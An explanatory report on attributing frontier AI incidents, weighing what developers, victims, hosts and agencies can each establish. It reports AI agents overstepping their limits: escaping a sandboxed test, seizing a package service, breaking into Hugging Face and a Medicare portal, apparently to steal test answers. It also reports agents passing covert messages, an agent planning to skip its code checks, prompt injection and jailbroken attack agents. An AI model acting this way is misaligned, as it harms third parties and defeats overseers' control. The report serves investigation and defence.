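# Who holds the forensic evidence after a frontier AI incident

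## What an investigation has to establish

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through misuse, theft or its own unsanctioned actions. Attribution means establishing afterwards which system acted, who ran or instructed it, and what caused it to act as it did. Many of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved AI agents, programs that use a language model to run commands, open web pages and send messages over many steps with little supervision. No single body holds all the evidence about such an event. The company that built the model and the victim each have some, while police, intelligence agencies and the state bodies that test models may have further evidence or none.

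In an invented case, a hospital group passes laboratory results, prescriptions and bed lists over one internal network. Late on a Saturday an AI agent logs in with a maintenance supplier's password, copies some patient files and stops the servers that carry laboratory results to the wards. Doctors go back to paper, and for eleven hours ambulances take patients elsewhere. By Monday the hospital's technicians have a list of connections from a rented server abroad, the name of the misused account, and about four thousand commands that arrived too fast for a person to have typed. The police, the health ministry and the supplier's insurer all ask who did it.

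The question of who was behind an incident was ambiguous long before AI agents. Clark and Landau pointed out that attribution on the internet can mean identifying the owner of a machine, its physical location or the individual responsible. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine, the person who pressed the keys and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which of these to identify depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. The hospital's technicians can block a machine without knowing any names, but a prosecutor needs to identify a person.

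When an AI agent is involved, a model chooses most of the commands, and that model may belong to a company that has no dealings with the hospital. Investigators therefore have to answer four separate questions: which model acted; where it ran and who controlled it; whether a person instructed it; and what in its training, instructions or surroundings produced the behaviour.

### Four questions and their evidence

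The technicians mostly hold telemetry, which is data that systems record automatically while they run, such as account activity, network connections and computing use. They can use it to show which machines connected, when, and with whose password, but not which model chose the commands, because a command looks much the same whatever wrote it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion and still did not know which model was behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

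Timing can suggest that a model was used. In an attack on a UK school estate in September 2026, investigators from the security company Bitdefender noticed that a complete rewrite of a failing command arrived 47 seconds after the previous attempt, about as fast as a trivial edit had. Other commands came between two and sixteen minutes apart, the pace of someone reading the output and thinking. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) reports the investigators' interpretation that a person was choosing the next step and a model was handling the retries. That interpretation is sensible, but a 47-second gap does not identify a particular model.

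The developer of a hosted model, one that customers reach over the internet, has the other half of the evidence. It normally records each request against a customer account, but it can't see what the agent then does in the outside world. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an attribution gap, because the victim has evidence of the agent's actions and the developer has the account, but neither can link the two alone. The paper proposes that an authorised body plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the developer to search a narrow window of its logs for that text. This works only if the agent is still active and somebody hosts the model, so it was no longer an option for the hospital by Monday, when the agent had gone.

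An incident may also involve more than one model. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*, relaying Reuters, describes a campaign against more than 1,200 commercial websites that reportedly combined models and tools associated with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Claude Code, a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic. Investigators need to establish each model's version as well as its name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a developer can update or withdraw a model between the incident and the inquiry. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Without that link, an investigator can only assume that the model being tested is the one that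 caused the harm.

Investigators have to locate both the model and the program that turns its answers into actions. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. With a hosted model, the weights stay in a data centre that the developer or its cloud partner controls, while the program runs on the operator's server, perhaps on another continent. To trace that server, investigators in Lin's account start from an internet address, find the provider that assigned it and subpoena the subscriber's name. The provider may have kept its assignment records only briefly, or several customers may have shared the address. The machine may also belong to a bystander. In Lin's invented example, the nearest computer belongs to an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, and the man at the keyboard is in Greece. In the hospital case, the trail leads to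 a server rental firm with a payment record, but the name on that record may be stolen, as the supplier's password was.

To establish whether an agent was instructed to act as it did, investigators need records from inside the agent. An activity log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, produced and did. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including its inputs, tool use, outputs and, where kept, its written reasoning. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, comparing copies of the disk from before and after each action. They found that transcripts were the richest single source. They sort an agent's actions into four groups: actions a user directly instructed, actions the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, actions it initiated itself, and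 actions nobody can now classify.

An instruction in a transcript does not identify its author, and the author may not be human. OpenClaw's main agent can start helper agents, and in a helper's transcript the main agent's orders can appear under the same "user" label as a human's messages. When a human did write the instructions, their words may be the only evidence of them that survives. Malbear Labs, a security research group, found more than 70 transcripts that an attacker had left in an unprotected directory after a two-week campaign against a European telecoms company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the transcripts showed the model (DeepSeek Flash) and an operator who wrote brief messages in Chinese, such as "Go on" and "Stop", set a target and put three machines off limits. Malbear judged the activity consistent with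 an operator of Chinese origin but did not link it to a state or name anyone. Investigators also need to check an agent's reports of its own success against the victim's systems. In this case, the agent reported reaching a database with what Malbear described as millions of patient records, and Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked that with the victims.

The cause of the behaviour is the hardest thing to establish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes in the system's design, its context and its errors of reasoning. The obvious place to start is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, because it may contain a plainly stated plan. But Ezell and colleagues caution that it may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, and Gruber and Hilgert add that developers moved during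 2025 towards encrypting it and releasing only summaries.

Investigators can run the suspected model again, but reruns can at most show how it tends to behave. When Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same reminder request under conditions as fixed as they could make them, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file instead. Suppose the suspected model stops the laboratory servers in three out of a hundred runs in a simulated hospital. That would make it a plausible cause of the incident, but would not show that it stopped the servers on that Saturday, or that it did so for the same reason.

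Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much access to a model's internals would help. In it, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has logs but no weights, reconstructs the path through its own systems with medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not why, and then finds that the provider has already updated the model. The confidence levels are illustrative, and the two researchers say that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across real investigations. They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour back to training data are often approximate in large models. Still, the party that was harmed usually has the least access to the evidence that best explains the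 cause.

The party that holds the evidence also has something to lose. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, is based on the observation that in such incidents "the record is produced by the suspects". That concern is about agents that log their own conduct, but it also applies to a developer that searches its own files to find out whether its product was at fault.

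### Five explanations for the same night

Nothing in the hospital's telemetry separates the following accounts of what happened, and each would call for a different response.

The simplest possibility is customer misuse, in which someone opened a paid account with a developer and directed the agent at the hospital. The developer's logs should then contain that customer's instructions and requests from the account that match Saturday's commands. Developers do find misuse on their own services. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding uses of its Claude models that could support biological weapons development.

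The agent may instead have gone beyond its instructions. For example, a security firm might have asked it to test the supplier's systems, and it then used the supplier's password to enter the hospital's. The same logs would exist, but they would start with a harmless task and later show the agent departing from it. Investigators would have to find where it departed and check whether it had read a planted message there, because a stranger's text on a web page or in an email can redirect an agent. If it had, a person did instruct the agent, but not the person who deployed it.

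A third possibility is that someone stole the weights. The thief runs a private copy, so the developer has no record of Saturday's requests. But its network security records may contain a trace of the copying from weeks or months earlier.

The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, so there is no theft to find. Anyone may run and alter the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used, so the operator's machine holds the only full record. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a campaign whose operator moved towards locally run models after commercial ones refused to attack. Researchers at the security company Acronis could reconstruct the campaign because he had left a server exposed, with more than 90,000 files and about nine gigabytes of logs. Similar mistakes exposed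 the telecoms transcripts and the website campaign that Reuters reported, but investigators cannot count on operators making them.

Finally, the model may come from another developer. One company's agent software can call another company's model. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, so similar style or behavior is weak evidence of which model was involved.

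An empty log search is consistent with several of these explanations. Suppose the police suspect a developer's model, and the developer searches its logs for Saturday night and finds nothing. A thief may have run a stolen copy, the attacker may have downloaded an open-weight model, or the model may have been a competitor's. The developer may also have already deleted the relevant logs. The empty search is evidence against customer misuse only if someone can show that the records were complete.

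### Findings, judgments and accusations

Technical attribution is a judgment from evidence, with a stated degree of confidence, about which system acted and who controlled it. For a legal finding of responsibility, a court or regulator applies a standard of proof and a rule about who must answer for what. The two can differ. Engineers might be certain that the agent came from the security firm's botched test, while a court holds the supplier partly liable for its careless handling of the password. Or engineers might identify the operator beyond reasonable doubt from intercepted messages that no government will let a court see.

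Legal findings also depend on chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. For a fixed file, the investigator normally computes a digital fingerprint when taking the copy, stores the copy where nobody can alter it, and logs each transfer. But an agent's memory and the documents it consults change from day to day, so investigators have to copy them at a known time and accept that the copy may differ from what the agent saw during the incident.

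A public accusation requires neither a court nor published proof, and it can have diplomatic consequences even when the evidence behind it is not public. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is not a purely technical problem and that it "is what states make of it". In a recent example, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from American models. China has publicly rejected the distillation claims and promised countermeasures if Washington uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

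### Who holds the evidence

The developer has the model, its training records and, if it hosts the model, customers' accounts and requests. The victim has the record of what happened on its own systems. Hosting companies, which rent out servers and carry traffic, know which customer rented which machine and when. Intelligence agencies may have signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications or data collected from networks and providers. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models and so know something about how they tend to behave. Contract evaluators, which are private organisations hired by developers, do similar testing.

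The table shows who would normally have first-hand evidence on each question. The developer's column applies when the developer hosted the model. If someone else ran it from stolen or downloaded weights, the developer would have first-hand evidence only about how the model was trained.

| Question | Developer | Victim | Hosting companies | Intelligence agencies | Government institutes | Contract evaluators |
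|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Yes | | | | | |
| Where did it run, and under whose control? | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Did a person instruct it? | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| What produced the behaviour? | Yes | Surroundings only | | | Tendencies only | Tendencies only |

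## Evidence held by victims and hosting companies

Hugging Face did not know whose model had broken into its systems in July 2026 until OpenAI contacted it about what looked like a separate problem. Both companies later published detailed accounts, which makes this the fullest public example of what a victim can and cannot establish from its own records.

### How two companies found they had the same incident

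Hugging Face uses a language model to separate worrying signals in its servers' telemetry from ordinary noise. Its staff discovered the intrusion because several of those signals fitted together. By then the intruder had spent a weekend moving through internal groups of servers and collecting access keys. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

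On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and attributed it to an autonomous agent system operating from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). Its investigators thought the software around the model looked like a tool for security research. They could not tell whether the model was a hosted one whose safeguards had been bypassed with prompts or an open-weight one that had no safeguards. The company informed the police and brought in outside forensic specialists. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still described the attacker only as an autonomous agent that had run the intrusion from start to finish.

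OpenAI, meanwhile, thought it was dealing with an internal matter. It was running its models, with some safeguards off, through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI lists several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and found agents leaving each other messages inside a service that supplied their software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

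A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and took it down. Engineers found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they shut it off, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

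On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts tied to the package service, which prompted the real search. That activity was part of an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, but the company says this attack played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators traced the agents' activity to an account at an outside storage provider, which the report calls Organization 1, and found credentials for Hugging Face among the files there.

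On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and that its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the same account of how OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

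The match therefore depended on two credentials, one account and one hostname. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had started out with Hugging Face keys that careless users had left on the public internet, where anybody could have picked them up. All four together are much harder to explain by coincidence. OpenAI treated the shared credentials as evidence of a possible connection, and the account and hostname as further support for it.

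Hugging Face thus held evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI's account of that day does not make clear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the hostname before OpenAI asked about the credentials. Recognising it would have been a good reason to call OpenAI, even though an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. The two companies were already in contact on 17 July, and if they had compared lists of hostnames then, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

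### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published its full reconstruction on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Schneier (2026) reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

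Hugging Face combined two sets of records. The first was some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved while working to stop the intrusion. These logs came from a code sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as the base for the whole campaign. The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The second set was Hugging Face's own platform logs, including those from the servers that process datasets. By comparing the two sets, investigators could match a command that an agent issued in the sandbox with its effect inside Hugging Face.

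According to Dubach, the agents had carried out 4,914 of the recovered actions, more than a quarter of the total, before the campaign entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's own servers could have recorded few of those actions. Without the outside sandbox logs, the company would have seen an intruder arrive with working keys but known much less about the two days of preparation.

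The total is a minimum because it covers only what investigators could recover. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it. Hugging Face's timeline starts where the recovered logs start. OpenAI could start earlier, with the message board in May and the agents reaching the internet on 8 July. OpenAI's report also describes agents using exposed Hugging Face user keys in May, during unrelated training work. To Hugging Face, that probably would have looked like a customer using the site.

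The reconstruction could not show which model chose the commands. According to OpenAI's report, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, did some of the rest. One of the GPT-5.6 agents repeated a method that the research model's agents had already used and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. In the victim's logs, this would look like one attacker using the same method twice. Only OpenAI could tell which model took each action, because it knew which model was behind each test run.

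Hugging Face could not reliably count the attackers either. Its summary refers to "the agent", although OpenAI found many agents in separate test runs, which had shared keys and techniques through the message board. (METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI allowed to examine the agents' behaviour, later published their own findings.)

The victim's evidence was better on motive. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. This fits Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to steal the answers to the test it was taking. But a person who wanted those answers, perhaps to make a rival model look good, would have taken the same files. Hugging Face presented its conclusion as an inference, and by then it knew what OpenAI had been testing.

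Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, so the July 27 document reflects more than the victim's own evidence. The July 16 disclosure better shows what Hugging Face could work out alone. In it, Hugging Face already drew on nearly as many recorded events as the final count and correctly identified an autonomous agent working through something like a security-research tool. OpenAI's later help seems to have added the developer's name and the test's purpose more than the sequence of events.

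For a week, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no suspect. Schneier, a security technologist, wrote that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Nothing in the July 16 disclosure would have ruled out that origin.

The developer's account can in turn help the victim assess its damage. OpenAI reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face can compare those figures with its own logs, and if the two differ, both companies would know where to look for missing records.

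### What the hosting companies knew

The hosting companies' customer records led to bystanders, much as in Lin's invented example. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open for anyone on the internet to run code, and that Modal's own platform remained secure (reposted in Willison, 2026). Modal could therefore name the customer, who was not the attacker. The Organization 1 account also belonged to an ordinary user, whose password or key had leaked.

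The stored files were more useful than the names on the accounts. The agents had used the Organization 1 account to store credentials and other material between 9 and 13 July, and OpenAI used those files to identify the keys it asked Hugging Face to cancel. An attacker or the account's real owner can delete such files at any time. These files were also publicly accessible, so OpenAI could not leave them in place. OpenAI says it used a controlled process to preserve the files and then remove them.

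Securing the victim's own machines can also conflict with preserving evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt the servers that the intruder had reached, and OpenAI wiped and reinstalled several of its own. Both had good reason to, because an intruder may have left a way back in, but wiping or rebuilding a server destroys any evidence that nobody has copied first. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage in early July. According to OpenAI's report, the company preserved the storage of the compromised service. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI copied the storage before it deleted the messages. An outside investigator would want to see the copy and a record of when OpenAI made it.

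### Who will analyse the logs

Hugging Face had the evidence within days, but when it sent the logs to leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company's disclosure does not name those models; *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers. Agents built on GLM-5.2 took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

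Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued on X that defenders under attack need access to near-frontier models "within hours or even minutes" and should not have to go through an application programme (Carrier Management, 2026). This is difficult for developers because an attacker can claim to be a defender and paste in the same commands. Vetting people in advance would help large companies with security teams, but it would be less useful to a hospital that had never expected to need access.

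Keeping the analysis in-house also avoids sending evidence to a developer whose model may have carried out the attack. Hugging Face noted with relief that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had left its systems. It did not know at the time which developer's model had attacked it. If a hosted model had accepted the logs, Hugging Face might have given its evidence to that developer before either company knew the developer's model was involved.

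Using a model as the analyst also has a drawback, because a court or an insurer would ask how it sorted thousands of actions into clusters and how often it mistook a decoy for real damage. Investigators can answer only if they keep the raw logs alongside the model's summary and check a sample by hand.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia the developer discovered the intrusion, and the victim seems not to have known about it until the developer wrote to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare,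 the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date most reports give.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while searching billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. At 2.42 am on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion by TechRadar's count, it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, and staff opened it the following afternoon during their daily check. OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

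Services Australia's security team began testing the claim on Monday 14 September. The next day it confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

No published evidence suggests that any Australian agency had noticed the intrusion on its own. In the tabled documents, the agency's work begins with OpenAI's email. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Confirming the weakness showed only that an agent could have got in as OpenAI described. Investigators would need the portal's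 logs from the morning of 19 June or OpenAI's transcript of the run to prove that an agent did so then and to list what it took.

The government could be fairly confident without OpenAI's help that the portal contained aggregate statistics and not patients' records. The public has mainly OpenAI's description of what the agent did there. In its email, the company said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence, but it would choose that evidence from its own records.

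Differences between the two victims probably explain much of the contrast. Hugging Face faced thousands of actions across many machines over several days, and its software looked for patterns among them. The Medicare agent was active for perhaps an hour on a site that anyone may query, and it used no account or password, so there was no stolen login to notice. OpenAI wrote nearly three months later. Lin's warning that providers may keep connection records only briefly also applies to government portals.

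The agent's other targets show how much a victim may miss. TechRadar listed three more bodies that OpenAI's models might have affected: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) puts the number of Australian government sites accessed at no fewer than four.

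At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response had not been good enough. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this with a much faster warning to the New South Wales government, which heard about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If he is right, notice came sooner because the developer had improved its monitoring, and the faster notice is not evidence that the agencies had become better at detecting intruders.

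Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The result may well be correct, but agencies that missed the Medicare intrusion would have little evidence of their own to check it against.

Both companies acknowledged at the hearing that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such an incident, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting when an AI system acts outside its intended behaviour. This requirement would help a victim only if the developer found the incident itself, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find this one.

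### Logs on a machine the attacker used

The most complete records in a misuse case may be on a computer that the attacker used. In 2026, researchers at OALABS, also known as OpenAnalysis, obtained such records by luck. An attacker had compromised a friend's server and was using it to launch further attacks. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, according to the researchers' report, which Tiberium reposted in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, on the server, and did most of the work with Claude Code.

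The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often typed only vague requests and Claude filled in the rest, from researching the targets to checking that it had gained access. Those prompts are direct evidence that a person started the attacks, which Hugging Face's logs could not have provided. According to the researchers' account in TechRadar, the sessions also contained the tools the agents used, the model's written reasoning and a record of policy violations. They included a CV with the attacker's full name, location and education.

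VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* says the record was so rich because the attacker ran the agents on the server itself, where their session files accumulated. If he had run them on his own laptop and used the server only as a relay, the server's owner would have found little more than connections and stolen files.

There have been similar cases. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos notes that these tools log prompts on the user's machine even though the model runs in the cloud. A conversation with a hosted model may therefore leave two records, one on that machine and one with the developer. Investigators who obtain both can compare them,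 and if the developer has deleted its copy or never stored one, the local file may be the only record left.

Local logs are easier to tamper with, because whoever controls the machine can edit or delete them, or plant false evidence such as someone else's CV. In the OALABS case, the chain of custody runs from the attacker to the server's owner, who was a victim rather than a forensic examiner, and then to the researchers. The owner cleaned the server after making the copy, so no one can make another. A prosecutor would want the developers' account records to confirm that the sessions took place and when.

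## What the developer's records can show

When a customer runs an agent on a hosted model, everything the model reads and writes passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore have records of the customer, the agent's run and the model. Each kind of record helps answer some of the four questions but is of little use for the others.

### From the account to the weights

Account and payment data help establish who controlled the agent. In the hospital case, the developer might find that someone opened the account nine days before the attack, paid with a prepaid card and gave a recovery address that two other accounts share. Police can follow these leads, although the name on the account may be as unreliable as the one on the server rental. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers, since one person can open several accounts and a group can share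 one. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, for example, but there may have been more or fewer than 832 people behind them.

Prompts and outputs are the best evidence of whether a person instructed the agent. They would show whether the hospital's attacker told the agent to stop the laboratory servers or only asked it to see what it could find. Before the recent incidents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommended activity logs partly because investigators can use them to tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user.

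Tool calls are the requests a model makes to the program around it, for example to run a command or open a web page. Investigators can match them against the victim's logs. If a command with an oddly misspelt file name reached the hospital at 23:14:07, and the developer has a tool call with the same misspelling from two seconds earlier, both almost certainly came from the same agent. Investigators can then identify both the model and the account. But a tool call alone doesn't show that the command ran as requested, because the customer's program may have blocked or changed it. The developer learns the result only if the program sends it back to the model.

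The chain of thought is mainly useful as evidence of the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its own code. In the hospital case, a line saying that the laboratory servers were slowing down the file transfer would suggest that the agent stopped the servers to speed up the transfer, and that nobody had set out to harm patients.

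Network and computing telemetry shows where requests came from, when they arrived and how fast. If they came from the rented server that the hospital's technicians had already found, the two sets of evidence support each other. When the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, its telemetry can also cover the agent's connections. Telemetry may hold the only trace of a theft of the model's weights.

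Version records identify the exact model and can also reveal the cause of an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Investigators would quickly find such a change in a dated log, but could not have identified it from users' messages alone.

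Training data and reward records (the scores that training uses to strengthen some behaviours over others) help to explain a model's general tendencies, but they are harder to interpret. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with all the records, the company offered only a hypothesis that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial separately.

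Investigators who have the weights can run the model again or examine its internal workings. They can also identify a model found on a seized computer if its weights match the developer's copy. However, ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so they contain no record of what the model did at the hospital.

### Three kinds of cause

Investigators who have the records also need to know what to look for in them. Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause behind an AI agent's behaviour. They adapt their method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions and the organisation that made that error likely.

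| Kind of cause | What may have gone wrong | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, feedback, training methods, the system prompt or the surrounding software | System prompts, change logs, technical documentation, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual | An unclear task, unsuitable or faulty tools, false or malicious information | User prompts, material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
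| Cognitive | The agent failed to notice something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice badly | Written reasoning, outputs and actions |

Written reasoning, outputs and timestamps can help with all three. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws observable in the agent's behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

One incident can have contextual, system and cognitive causes at once. Suppose the hospital's agent read a planted message in the supplier's online manual and obeyed it. The message was a contextual cause. Perhaps the software around the model should have filtered it out, and that failure would be a system cause. The agent also made a cognitive error when it treated a stranger's text as an order from its user. The supplier could fix the manual, but only the developer could train the model to be less likely to obey such messages.

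Ezell and colleagues try the method on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that got the assistant to disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts that passed between Copilot's components, and its outputs and reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would also need the change log for Copilot's defences.

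To meet those needs, the paper recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with timestamps, anonymised user identifiers and the model version. They would keep these records for a set initial period, and longer if an investigation required it. They could keep logs longer from the start where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money or reads material about weapons. They should also keep a change log for every version of the model, and record how the agent got access to each tool and what state the tool was in before and after.

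Investigators would get the fuller records on request, while a routine incident report could contain a redacted version. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access to the model itself, either at the developer's premises or through a special connection. They acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete, and they had no confidential records to test it on. The paper is most useful as a checklist of records to request before anyone deletes them.

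### Running the model again

Investigators can rerun the model with one detail changed and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a log. For example, they could put the model through the same situation a hundred times with the planted message in the supplier's manual and a hundred times without it. If the model stopped the laboratory servers in 40 of the runs with the message and in none of the others, the message very probably contributed. They could compare two versions of the model in the same way to find out whether an update had introduced the behaviour.

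An exact repeat is unlikely, though. A language model normally chooses each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same input can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely choices, and a number called the seed can make the draw repeatable. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both.

Small differences also accumulate over a long run. FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), the programme of a research workshop, describes agent runs of hundreds of steps in which each step depends on the tool calls and stored notes from earlier ones. If an agent had a 99% chance of repeating each of 200 steps, it would have about a 13% chance of repeating the whole run (0.99²⁰⁰). Investigators can avoid much of this drift by restarting the agent just before the harmful act, but they need a complete transcript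 up to that point.

Failure to reproduce an act in reruns is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't commit it. If a model does something in one run out of a hundred, a hundred reruns will miss it about 37% of the time. Across millions of customer runs, a developer will see far rarer acts, which reruns are even more likely to miss. Conditions will also have changed by the time of the rerun. The hospital will have replaced the stolen password, websites will have new text, and the developer may have added safeguards.

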